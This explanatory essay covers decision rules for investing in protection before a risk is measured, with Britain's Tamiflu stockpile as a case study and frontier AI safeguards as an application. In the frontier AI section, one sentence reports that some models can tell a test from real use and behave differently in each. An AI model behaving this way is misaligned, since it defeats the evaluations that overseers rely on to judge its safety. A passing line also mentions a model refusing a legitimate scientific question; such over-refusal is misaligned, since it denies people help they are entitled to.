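# Committing Safety Investment to a Risk Before It Is Measured: Decision Rules and Contested Evidence in Frontier AI

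## The decision and the terms it needs

Early commitment means committing money, staff, computing power or safeguards to a risk before anyone has measured it. Governments do this when they buy medicines against an epidemic that may never come, as Britain did when it stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, have begun to do so too. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

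In each of these cases, a danger may or may not be real, and protection against it takes months or years to build. The study or experience that would show how large the danger is comes only after the protection has to be ordered. The decision-maker therefore has to choose without that evidence, and delaying the choice carries its own risk.

### Probability, loss and hazard

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is, and it means little without a time period. If a health ministry puts the probability of a severe epidemic at 5 percent over five years, it means that about five in a hundred such periods would include one. Dangers that have never occurred leave no record to count, so their probabilities are judgements, on which competent people may differ widely.

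Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An epidemic that would cost £10 billion and has a 5 percent probability carries an expected loss of £500 million. The actual loss will be either £10 billion or nothing, but the expected loss can be compared with the price of protection.

Hazard is the chance per month or year that the harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The term comes from medical statistics. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, describe it as the event rate at a given moment for a patient who has survived up to that moment. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. They give its relation to survival: H equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the event has not happened. Turned round, this yields the probability that it has:

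P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Simple addition would give 12 percent. The true figure is lower because the hazard in December applies only if nothing happened from January to November. The difference hardly matters over one year, but over ten years addition gives an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives 70 percent.

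The hazard can change over time. If it is 1 percent a month for six months and then 3 percent a month for the next six, H is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 and the probability for the year is about 21 percent. The conversion also works in reverse, so the ministry's 5 percent over five years corresponds to a steady hazard of a little under 0.09 percent a month. Many safety specialists, including Bengio and colleagues, also use "hazard" to mean any event or activity that could cause harm, without referring to a rate.

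### Lead time and irreversibility

Lead time is the interval between paying for a protection and having it work. Suppose a health ministry is considering a vaccine plant that takes 18 months to build, and the hazard of an epidemic is 1 percent a month. If the ministry signs the contract today, the probability that an epidemic arrives before the first dose is 1 − e^(−0.18), about 16 percent. If it first spends six months on a study, the unprotected period grows to 24 months and the probability to about 21 percent.

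Lead times in AI vary as much as they do in medicine. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, so a thief who copies them has the model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers could introduce some protections against such theft fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. They also report that at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. If that gap holds, and a government starts building a three-year defence only when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, the defence will be ready about two years after open-weight models gain that ability.

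A step is irreversible to the extent that nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses. A government that buys a stockpile for £200 million and could resell it for £150 million has spent £50 million irreversibly. If nobody else would buy the stockpile, the whole £200 million is irreversible. Harm can also be irreversible, most clearly when people die, and so can the act that exposes people to it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, hosting sites can take down their copies, but nobody can recall the copies users have already saved.

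### How likely the danger is, and how well the protection works

Expected loss covers only half of the problem, because protection seldom removes a danger completely. The decision-maker faces two unknowns: the probability of the harm, and the share of the loss that the protection would prevent if the harm came. Protection is worth buying, on a plain comparison of averages, when

probability × share prevented × loss > cost of protection.

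With a loss of £10 billion and a protection that costs £200 million, the expected saving in millions of pounds comes out as follows.

| Probability of the harm | Protection prevents 20% of the loss | Prevents 50% | Prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| 5% | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| 10% | 200 | 500 | 800 |

If a ministry doubles its estimate of the danger from 5 to 10 percent, the protection must still prevent a fifth of the loss to break even. Arguments about how likely a danger is often crowd out the question of how much of the loss the protection would prevent, although both count equally in the calculation.

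Estimating the probability of the danger and the effectiveness of the protection takes different evidence. A survey of outbreaks may improve the ministry's estimate of the probability but not its knowledge of how well the drug works, while a clinical trial does the reverse. The two unknowns can also be linked. The decision depends on how well the protection works if the danger is real, and it may work worst in that case. A filter that blocks 80 percent of dangerous requests to today's models may block far fewer once a model is capable enough to do serious damage. Bengio and colleagues say more generally that it remains hard to predict whether present safeguards will work for more capable systems.

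Measurement here means a study or test whose result would change the decision, such as a trial, an evaluation of an AI model or a record of incidents. At a probability of 5 percent, the protection in the table pays for itself if it prevents more than 40 percent of the loss, so a trial that might return either 20 or 60 percent is a measurement. A trial that could only distinguish 60 percent from 80 would add to knowledge but would not count as a measurement, because the ministry would buy the protection in either case.

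### The two errors and who bears them

A decision can later prove wrong in two ways. The decision-maker may have paid for protection that nobody needed, or may have left people unprotected from a real danger. If protection is in place on time but fails, the money is spent and the harm still happens.

Either error becomes clear only in hindsight, and such an error does not prove that the decision was bad. A ministry may be right to buy protection every time it faces a danger that has a 5 percent chance of occurring, even though 19 times in 20 the purchase will end in a write-off, meaning that the ministry discards the protection unused.

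The burden of unneeded protection falls mainly on the taxpayers or shareholders who paid for it, though some reaches customers, such as a biologist whose legitimate question an AI model refuses to answer. When protection is missing, the harm often falls on people who had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure because many harms from AI affect third parties, it is unclear how far existing liability law covers them, and a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to one that does not. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £200 million and would avert £250 million of expected loss, of which the developer would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost customers. Installing it would leave society £50 million better off but the developer £175 million worse off.

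A government is in a different position, because the citizens who pay for a stockpile are largely the ones it would protect. That holds less well for AI, where a model built in one country may cause harm in another.

The errors can also differ enormously in size. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of each error for a proposed treaty under which governments would halt work that brings artificial superintelligence materially closer. If governments wrongly decline to sign, the listed consequence is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, a nation forgoes economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty or break it. The list does not include probabilities. A head of government would still need a probability for each consequence, and the dispute over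 the treaty is mostly about those probabilities.

### Frontier AI and the evidence dilemma

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Such a model learns its abilities from very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers, so its developers cannot fully predict what it will be able to do. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model is nearly always new, with little or no history of use from which to estimate its risks. Tests before release only partly fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make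 errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. Harm in actual use takes time to appear and longer to count. The developer has much of the early evidence, which makes it the evidence holder. It knows what went into the training and how the model did on internal tests, and it has commercial reasons to publish little of this. Meanwhile the best models improve markedly from month to month, so a careful study may describe a model that its users have already replaced.

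This lag creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma adds to the two errors the risk that an early measure is the wrong one and is then hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's abilities by giving it more computing power while it answers, which the threshold does not count.

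In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview that the news site published with the report's launch, the report's chair said that the technology was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks. He was speaking of his own field of concern, and the report recommends no policy. The dilemma as stated also does not settle which side weighs more in a given case. Waiting loses little if a protection takes two weeks to put in place and the harm is slow and reparable, but it can lose nearly everything the protection was for if the protection takes three years and the harm is permanent.

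Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies grade each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of an error, and tighten controls accordingly. He rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. The proposal is sensible, though he acknowledges that it is untested, and it leaves open how much a ministry should spend. Specialists have not agreed on a method for deciding that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved which decision-making approaches can support trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

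### What a developer or a government can commit

Money is the most obvious of many things a decision-maker can commit, and these differ in how much can be recovered if the danger proves small.

| Resource | A developer might | A government might | If the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | fund outside safety research | fund research and testing bodies | only the unspent part returns |
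| Staff | move engineers from products to safety | hire evaluators and inspectors | people can change jobs; their past months are gone |
| Computing power | reserve chips for safety research | buy chips for public testing | the chips keep their use; the hours do not return |
| Safeguards | vet users, filter outputs, guard weights | require screening of synthetic DNA orders | software is easy to switch off, a hardened building is not |
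| Stockpiles | keep offline copies of critical systems | store vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | medicines expire |
| Delay | postpone a release | make release wait for an outside test | lost sales and lost benefits to users |

A laboratory's safety share is the fraction of its computing power that goes to safety research. The term is useful because computing power is among a frontier developer's scarcest resources, and whatever safety researchers use is unavailable for training the next model.

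Funding was uneven at the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues report up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and $10 million from the developer Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. They compare these sums with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and a pledge of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's computing infrastructure project. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers a group of causes, including protection against AI risks. A pledge becomes an early commitment only when the party that made it can no longer quietly withdraw.

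Bengio and colleagues list stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment among the ways to recover from an AI-assisted biological attack, but they caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures would work in an AI context. The stockpiles would also be useful in a natural epidemic, which makes them less likely to be wasted.

Developers' own policies deal mostly with two resources, safeguards and delay. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds several recurring parts, including capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risk, security for the weights, limits on how users can reach dangerous capabilities, and conditions for halting a planned release. A developer can halt a release almost immediately and without buying anything, so it can do this when every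 other protection would come too late. The longer the halt lasts, the more the developer gives up. Halting has a further advantage for open-weight models, because a developer can still publish the weights after a six-month delay but cannot take them back once they are published.

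## How Britain stockpiled Tamiflu

In the early 2000s bird flu was passing to humans, and health officials in many countries feared a pandemic, in which a new strain of influenza spreads around the world and most people have no immunity to it. Manufacturers need about half a year to produce a vaccine for a new strain, so a vaccine would come too late for the first months, but governments could buy antiviral drugs in advance. One such drug is Tamiflu, Roche's brand of oseltamivir, which blocks enzymes that the influenza virus needs to spread.

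The European Commission licensed Tamiflu in 2002 based on trials in seasonal influenza. The drug shortened the illness by about a day if patients started it within 48 hours, and it protected some people who took it around the time of exposure. The trials provided much less evidence about pneumonia, hospital admission and death, which are so rare in seasonal influenza that a trial of ordinary size records too few cases to show whether the drug reduces them. Nobody had tested the drug in a pandemic, because none had occurred since its invention.

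*Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a memorandum to members of Parliament from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, describes how the Department of Health used this evidence to decide on its purchases.

### The first purchase, 2005

In February 2005 the health secretary accepted a proposal from Sir Nigel Crisp, the department's most senior official, to stockpile enough antivirals for 25 percent of the population by 2008-09. World Health Organization (WHO) modelling of earlier pandemics had put the share of people infected at 25 to 45 percent, so the target was at the bottom of the range. Doctors would give the drug only to people who were already ill, because protecting their households as well would have required a much larger stock. Officials noted that Tamiflu had a shelf life of five years, so the department would have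 to start replacing the stock after 2010-11.

The department wrote no business case, in which officials normally weigh costs against expected benefits before asking for money, because it considered the matter too urgent. Ministers instead had WHO guidance from 2004, which stated that antivirals could reduce complications, hospital admissions and, potentially, deaths. The WHO based this guidance on evidence from seasonal influenza, the only evidence available.

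This early commitment was fairly cautious. The quantity was modest, the intended use was the one with the best trial support, and Britain would have been at the back of a worldwide queue if it had ordered the drug after a pandemic began. Urgency is a weaker excuse for the department's conduct in the years that followed. It set up a scientific advisory group only after the decision, and it spent £145 million on the stock in 2006-07 but did not produce a business case until 2008. The pandemic that arrived in June 2009 was swine flu, a different strain from the one that had caused the alarm.

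### The 2008 business case

By then the department wanted a much larger stock. Its 2007 review of the evidence had concluded that giving antivirals to patients' household contacts could have a greater effect than treating only the patients. The review also advised holding a second drug in case the virus became resistant to Tamiflu. The business case therefore proposed antivirals for 80 percent of the population, in two stages, alongside antibiotics for 25 percent and vaccines for 45 percent. The Treasury approved it in December 2008.

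The department estimated the net benefit of the whole package in a worst-case pandemic at £32.4 billion a year if pandemics come every 33 years, which was the business case's base assumption. With one every 100 years, its more sceptical alternative, the estimate was £10.5 billion a year. Both figures imply a saving of a little over £1 trillion per pandemic. Even if antivirals accounted for a small part of that and worked much less well than expected, some stock would still look worth buying. This kind of calculation can justify almost any purchase, so it is a poor guide to how much to buy.

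To estimate the benefit of the antivirals, the modellers assumed that the drug would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50 percent. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning across government, had reviewed the evidence for that assumption in 2007. It reported no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths, and very limited evidence that they reduced complications and admissions.

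The number came from the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Advisory Committee, the enlarged successor to the group that the department had set up after the 2005 decision. According to the National Audit Office, the committee inferred part of the effect from published evidence on complications and hospital admissions, and for deaths it used an unpublished analysis of claims made to an American health insurer. Researchers had presented that analysis at a scientific congress in Malta in 2005.

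Insurance claims can be informative because they cover many more patients than a trial and include rare outcomes. But they are weak support for a figure this important, because people who see a doctor and collect a prescription within two days of falling ill differ in many ways from people who do not, and some of those differences also affect who dies. Outside scientists could not check how the analysts had dealt with this problem, since there was no paper. The analysis also concerned seasonal influenza in the United States, while the decision concerned a new virus in Britain.

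The committee may have had no better number. The department needed an estimate, and zero would also have been a guess. But the business case lacked a second calculation at, say, 10 percent, which would have shown the Treasury how much of the case depended on the insurance data. Tests of the drug in ordinary influenza have since found much smaller effects than the business case assumed. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza*, a review that pooled 73 trials with 34,332 participants, found that antivirals had little or no effect on deaths. Among high-risk patients, oseltamivir lowered the rate of hospital admission by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

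### What the second 25 percent would add

In the same business case, modellers compared cover for 25 percent of the population with cover for 50 percent. The larger stock yielded only small additional benefits in the worst case and none in the other scenarios.

The reason was that the modellers assumed doctors would first treat the people most likely to die. The first courses would then prevent most of the deaths the drug could prevent, and later courses would go to people who would nearly all have survived without it.

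An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of a country's 60 million people fall ill. Without treatment, 2 percent of the 10 million high-risk patients and 0.2 percent of the other 20 million would die, a total of 240,000 deaths, 200,000 of them in the high-risk group. Suppose also that the drug halves each patient's risk of death. A stock for 25 percent of the population contains 15 million courses, enough for half the patients.

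| Stock | Deaths prevented if high-risk patients come first | Deaths prevented if treatment is first come, first served |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (15 million courses) | 105,000 | 60,000 |
| 50 percent (30 million courses) | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Gain from the second 15 million | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The second half of the stock prevents one seventh as many deaths as the first if targeting is perfect, and just as many if there is no targeting. If only a quarter of the population fell ill, the smaller stock would be enough to treat every patient and the larger one would prevent no more deaths. A weaker drug lowers every figure in proportion. If it prevented a tenth of deaths instead of half, the second 15 million courses would prevent another 3,000 deaths with perfect targeting and 12,000 with none.

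So the case for 50 percent depended heavily on whether targeting would work, and the National Audit Office gave two reasons why it might not. First, planners base their lists of at-risk people, such as the elderly and those with heart or lung disease, on experience with seasonal influenza, and a new strain may kill a different group. Second, it is hard to identify high-risk patients and get the drug to them within two days while clinics are overwhelmed, and to turn away worried people lower on the list.

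The department's own advisers shared the doubt. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), a transcript of a hearing before the MPs who scrutinise public spending, Dame Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer, called the assumptions about the effect of coverage "rather optimistic". She added that whether the stock was cost-effective depended on how deaths were split between at-risk people and everyone else. That is a fair defence of buying more than 25 percent, but it means the department based its choice on a factor that its published calculation had assumed away.

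### The 2009 pandemic and the write-offs

By March 2009 the stock covered 50 percent of the population, 35 percent with Tamiflu and 15 percent with Relenza. The department bought Relenza, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline, as a reserve in case the flu virus became resistant to Tamiflu. The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Advisory Committee, whose members included a GlaxoSmithKline representative, had endorsed the second drug.

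The WHO declared a pandemic in June. Between May and November the department raised the stock to 80 percent, adding only Tamiflu. The total matched the business case. That plan was to use the extra stock to protect patients' households, but the cabinet's emergency committee approved it as a margin for treating the sick.

The pandemic proved mild, and Britain used little of what it had bought. The National Audit Office gives the totals, in 2011-12 prices:

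| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on Tamiflu, 2006-07 to 2012-13 | £424 million |
| Spending on Relenza, same period | £136 million |
| Tamiflu bought | just under 40 million units |
| Tamiflu used, 2009-10 to 2012-13 | 2.4 million units |
| Tamiflu written off, 2009-10 to 2012-13 | 10 million units |
| Of which lost to poor storage records | 6.5 million units, worth £74 million |

Patients used about 6 percent of the Tamiflu the department bought, and the department wrote off a quarter. Of the units written off, 3.5 million had expired, a loss the auditor considered inevitable given the long gaps between pandemics.

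The other 6.5 million units had not expired. During the pandemic the department had sent Tamiflu to sites around the country, and when the unused packs came back, nobody could show that the sites had kept them below 25°C, as the drug requires. The department had to discard them all, including any that were still usable. Temperature records would have cost very little compared with the £74 million lost, which is more than a sixth of everything spent on Tamiflu. The department issued new guidance on storage in 2010.

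Late delivery also limited the benefit of the courses people took. In July 2009 the government had set up the National Pandemic Flu Service, a website and call centres through which patients could get authorisation to collect antivirals without seeing a doctor, but a 2013 evidence review for the department indicated that patients had often received the drug too late to benefit. The business case was based on the stock preventing 40 to 50 percent of deaths and admissions. Treatment started on the fourth day of illness would not achieve that, even if the drug worked well when started on the first.

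### The return to 50 percent

After the pandemic the stock stood at 60 percent and was shrinking as packs expired. In March 2011 the department decided that cost and practicality made it unrealistic to hold more than 50 percent, and it drew up an addendum to the 2008 business case. The government confirmed the 50 percent level in its influenza strategy that November.

New modelling from 2010 supported the decision by showing that enough stock for 50 percent of the population was likely to be highly cost-beneficial compared with none. But the alternative under consideration was 25 percent, and the 2008 figures still showed little or no gain from doubling that. The department gave other reasons for staying at 50 percent. It doubted that targeting would work, wanted to hold two drugs, and had to consider the practicalities of distribution. It also wanted to keep public confidence by being able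 to offer treatment to everyone who fell ill.

The last reason deserves more weight than a health model gives it. A government that holds enough for half of its patients has to ration, and rationing in an emergency can cause panic and unfairness however well the drug works. But public confidence is a separate benefit, and the department estimated neither its value nor its cost. Relying on that benefit is also awkward when the drug's ability to prevent deaths is in doubt, because the confidence may then rest on a mistaken belief.

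### Two verdicts on the purchase

The National Audit Office concluded in May 2013 that stockpiling was in line with WHO guidance and was "likely to be justified even with more cautious assessments" of how well the drugs work. It said that nobody can determine the ideal level between 25 and 50 percent, because nobody can know what the next virus will be like, but that every stock in that range is cost-effective. The auditor did not evaluate the drug or judge value for money. It recommended that the department learn more about how much the stock would reduce complications and deaths, and commission independent research if necessary.

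MPs were harsher. In *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014), a statement published with its January report, the Public Accounts Committee said that the case for the current level of stockpiling rested on judgement rather than evidence of effectiveness in a pandemic. It was also alarmed that Roche had for years withheld full trial reports from independent researchers. The department was about to spend £49 million replacing expired stock, and the committee asked it first to review how much cover was needed, taking into account what other countries held and the expiry of the Tamiflu patent in 2016.

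Both bodies accepted that the evidence was thin, and their verdicts are compatible. If a pandemic could cost hundreds of billions of pounds, spending a few hundred million on even a mediocre drug can be justified, so the auditor's conclusion that some stock was worth having is sound. The case for any particular size of stock is weaker. The finding that every level of cover between 25 and 50 percent was cost-effective rests on comparing each level with having no stock, so it could hold even if the second 25 points added almost nothing. At the end of 2011-12 the department valued its antivirals at £363 million, for cover of somewhere between 50 and 60 percent. At that rate, 25 points of cover would cost roughly £150 million to £180 million each time the stock needed replacing.

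The committee was right that the decision rested on judgement, but judgement was unavoidable on the main question, because no trial could have tested the drug against a pandemic virus before one existed. The department could have tested the other unknown, whether doctors can find and treat high-risk people first, at any time. A realistic exercise in a few regions would probably have cost a small fraction of what the second half of the stock cost. If it had shown that targeting works, the department could have stayed near 25 percent.

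At the hearing in October 2014, MPs asked the Chief Medical Officer whether the money had been wasted. "I would spend it again," Davies replied. She pointed to records of more than 29,000 patients from the 2009 pandemic, who died half as often when treatment began within 48 hours. Fiona Godlee, editor of the *British Medical Journal*, answered that such data might justify a stock for the seriously ill, but the department had bought enough to treat the healthy as well, without evidence that they would benefit. Her objection applies most strongly to the second 25 percent, because under the department's own targeting plan those courses would go to people at low risk.

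### The stockpile today

The department spent the £49 million in 2013-14 and kept on buying. In *Influenza* (2021), a written answer to Parliament from the Department of Health and Social Care, the minister Maggie Throup said that the stock was still large enough to treat 50 percent of the population and still consisted only of Tamiflu and Relenza. A later answer from the same department puts England's total spending on pandemic antivirals from 2006-07 to 2022-23 at £840 million, not adjusted for inflation. About £318 million of that came after the auditor's memorandum. The first Tamiflu purchase had a shelf life of five years, but manufacturers had extended this to seven for newer stock, including at least some of the Tamiflu bought from 2009 onwards. With a seven-year life, the heavy purchases of 2018 to 2021, worth about £201 million, begin to expire in the mid-2020s, when the department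 will again have to decide how much to hold.

The UK government (2026) has withdrawn *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011), the strategy that had confirmed the 50 percent level, and replaced it in March with a strategy for pandemics of every kind. The new strategy keeps influenza antivirals and commits the government to maintaining stocks of available products "at their target volumes", without specifying a percentage. Stocks can also fall below target, as supplies of protective equipment did in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to board minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026).

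The strategy also proposes to explore "dynamic stockpiling", in which reserves usually rotate into everyday use before they expire. That would reduce write-offs of antibiotics, which hospitals use constantly. It would have done little to reduce write-offs of Tamiflu in the period the auditor examined, when GPs and hospitals spent only £2.7 million on the drug in about a decade, compared with £424 million spent on the stockpile.

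New evidence has reopened the dispute over the drug. In 2026 REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care units, stopped randomly assigning critically ill influenza patients to oseltamivir after the results crossed a preset threshold for harm relative to no antiviral. About 14 percent of patients died without the drug and about 20 percent with it (Viele, 2026, *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results and Discussion*). These findings are preliminary and concern 442 people who were already very ill, whereas the stockpile exists mainly to treat patients early and at home. The results are most relevant to the argument that the drug should at least be kept for the sickest. In *An Open Letter Demanding Answers from the UK CMOS on Oseltamivir*, the newsletter Trust the Evidence, whose writers include long-standing critics of the drug, asked Britain's chief medical officers for an independent review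 of prescribing and stockpiling. Official guidance, updated since the trial, still recommends oseltamivir as the first treatment for severe influenza.

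## Deciding whether to act now or wait for measurement

When Britain ordered its first Tamiflu in 2005, no study under way could have shown how well the drug would work against a pandemic strain, so the health department would have learned little by waiting. In other cases, results from a trial or test are due within months, and the decision-maker can wait for them. Whether waiting is wise depends mainly on how much the protection would still help if bought afterwards.

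### Three thresholds

Suppose a danger would cost a country £1,000 million if it is real, and spending £30 million on protection today would prevent 60 percent of that loss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. All sums below are in millions of pounds.

If the government must buy now or never, the purchase costs 30 whether or not the danger is real and saves 600 if it is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the average saving is 600p, so the government should buy if 600p is more than 30, which means p is above 5 percent.

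A government could also wait a year for a free study that will show for certain whether the danger is real. It would buy protection only if it was needed, but by then the protection would prevent only 20 percent of the loss.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 600 − 30 = 570 | −30 |
| Wait for the study | 200 − 30 = 170 | 0 |
| Advantage of buying now | 400 | −30 |

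Buying now is better than waiting when its average advantage, 400p, exceeds its average waste, 30(1 − p). This happens when 430p > 30, or p is above 7.0 percent. At 6 percent, buying now is worth 6 on average, which is better than doing nothing, but waiting is worth 10.2.

If protection bought after the study would still prevent 60 percent of the loss, buying early gains nothing when the danger is real and wastes 30 when it is not. Waiting is then better at any probability of danger short of certainty, even 99 percent.

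One formula covers all three cases. Let D be the extra loss that early buying prevents if the danger is real, and S the money it wastes if the danger is not. The government should act now when

p > S / (D + S).

The middle column below applies it to the example. The right-hand column assumes the government could resell unneeded protection for 20, so S is only 10.

| Share of the loss that late buying prevents | Act now above this probability | The same, if unneeded protection resells for 20 |
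|---|---|---|
| 3% or less | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| 55% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 60% | never | never |

The threshold for acting now stays low until late protection is nearly as good as early protection, and then it rises steeply. Even a perfect, free study is a weak reason to wait if most of the benefit is lost during the wait. Real studies cost money and can be wrong, which further weakens the case for waiting.

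Late protection is worse than early protection mainly because protection takes time to build. Suppose the harm would strike in 18 months and the study takes 12. If protection takes six months or less to build, it will be ready in time even if the government orders it after the study, so the government should wait. If it takes between six and 18 months, it will be ready in time only if the government orders it before the study ends, and the threshold for ordering it now is 5 percent. Usually nobody knows when the harm would strike. The 20 percent in the example could then represent a one-in-three chance that protection ordered after the study arrives in time, since a third of 60 is 20.

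Lead time therefore determines whether to act now or wait over a wide range of probabilities. It is also easier to estimate than the probability. Experts may disagree tenfold about the probability of a danger that has never occurred, but a contractor can usually estimate how long a vaccine plant takes to build to within a few months. A faster study helps in the same way as faster construction. In the 18-month case, cutting six months from either gives the government the same extra time.

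### Option value on both sides

At a probability of 6 percent, waiting was worth 10.2, all of it from the study. Without the study, a government that waited would still put the probability at 6 percent a year later, and late protection would cost 30 to save an average of 12. The 10.2 is an option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Economists first worked this out for the protection of wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore. Suppose a dam is worth 50, and the valley it would flood will prove to be worth either nothing or 90, with equal probability. The valley is worth 45 on average, so a plain comparison favours the dam. But suppose the government could learn the valley's value by waiting ten years, which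 would reduce the dam's value by 5 in lost electricity. Half the time it would then build a dam worth 45, and half the time it would keep a valley worth 90. The average is 67.5, compared with 50 from building now. Arrow and Fisher concluded that in such cases an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. The OECD, which credits the idea to all three, uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay without new information only postpones the same decision.

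Investment theorists later applied the same reasoning to firms, which should generally demand more than a break-even return before making an investment they can't reverse. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) models a firm that invests even less as its odds become more ambiguous.

The prospect of learning favours protecting the land now in the valley example, because the harm is irreversible, but favours delaying protection in the first example, because the payment is irreversible. Most real decisions involve both irreversible harm and irreversible spending. The OECD notes that the benefits lost and the costs of a policy may each be irreversible. The formula weighs the two against each other, since irreversible harm increases D and irreversible spending increases S. If the government can recover 20 of the 30 it spends, the threshold in the main example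 drops from 7.0 to 2.4 percent.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act now and sunk costs are a reason to wait, so neither settles the question alone. Both were substantial for the Tamiflu stockpile, because the drug expired and the deaths would have been permanent. A developer that holds back a model's weights loses only the months of delay, so S is fairly small, while the harm from publishing them may be irreversible. Such a delay can make sense at a much lower probability than a far more expensive stockpile that prevents the same extra loss and has no resale value.

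When protection is a matter of degree, the effect of learning is harder to predict. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, studied a society that emits a pollutant over two periods and learns before the second how harmful it is. Damage depends on total emissions. The prospect of learning makes early caution less necessary, because society can cut back later if the pollutant proves very harmful, but also more useful, because lower emissions now leave more room to respond to the findings.

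Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. For the utility functions that economists most often use, the dividing line is a relative risk aversion of 1, the value for someone to whom a doubling of income is worth the same at every income. Below 1, the prospect of better information justifies more prevention today, and above 1 it justifies less. Economists commonly assume values above 1, which in this model means less prevention. The case for early caution is stronger if past emissions limit what society can do later, for instance because it cannot remove a pollutant already released. The paper tests the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty should lead to stronger measures today, and finds that it holds only under particular conditions.

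Protection can also go out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm deciding when to install an AI system while the technology keeps improving. Faster progress can make it sensible to wait if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and is writing about business adoption, but safeguards face the same problem. If a filter designed for this year's models would prevent 30 percent of the loss in the example instead of 60, and late protection would still prevent 20, D falls from 400 to 100 and the threshold rises from 7 to 23 percent. Secure buildings and staff who know how to test models lose less of their value than filters do when the models change. Tewari also separates waiting from running a pilot, which is worthwhile when the skills the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs.

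### Whether learning requires use

A government faces the same choice when it decides how quickly to let a new technology spread. Slowing the spread provides early protection, but people go without the technology's benefits.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it slightly more likely that none is coming.

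In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the probability falls to about 13 percent after ten quiet years and about 8 percent after 20. Half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each affected sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Under the best plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

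Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should, counterintuitively, take longer to adopt. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Second, if the technology will be far more valuable in the future, a short delay gives up only a small share of its total benefits.

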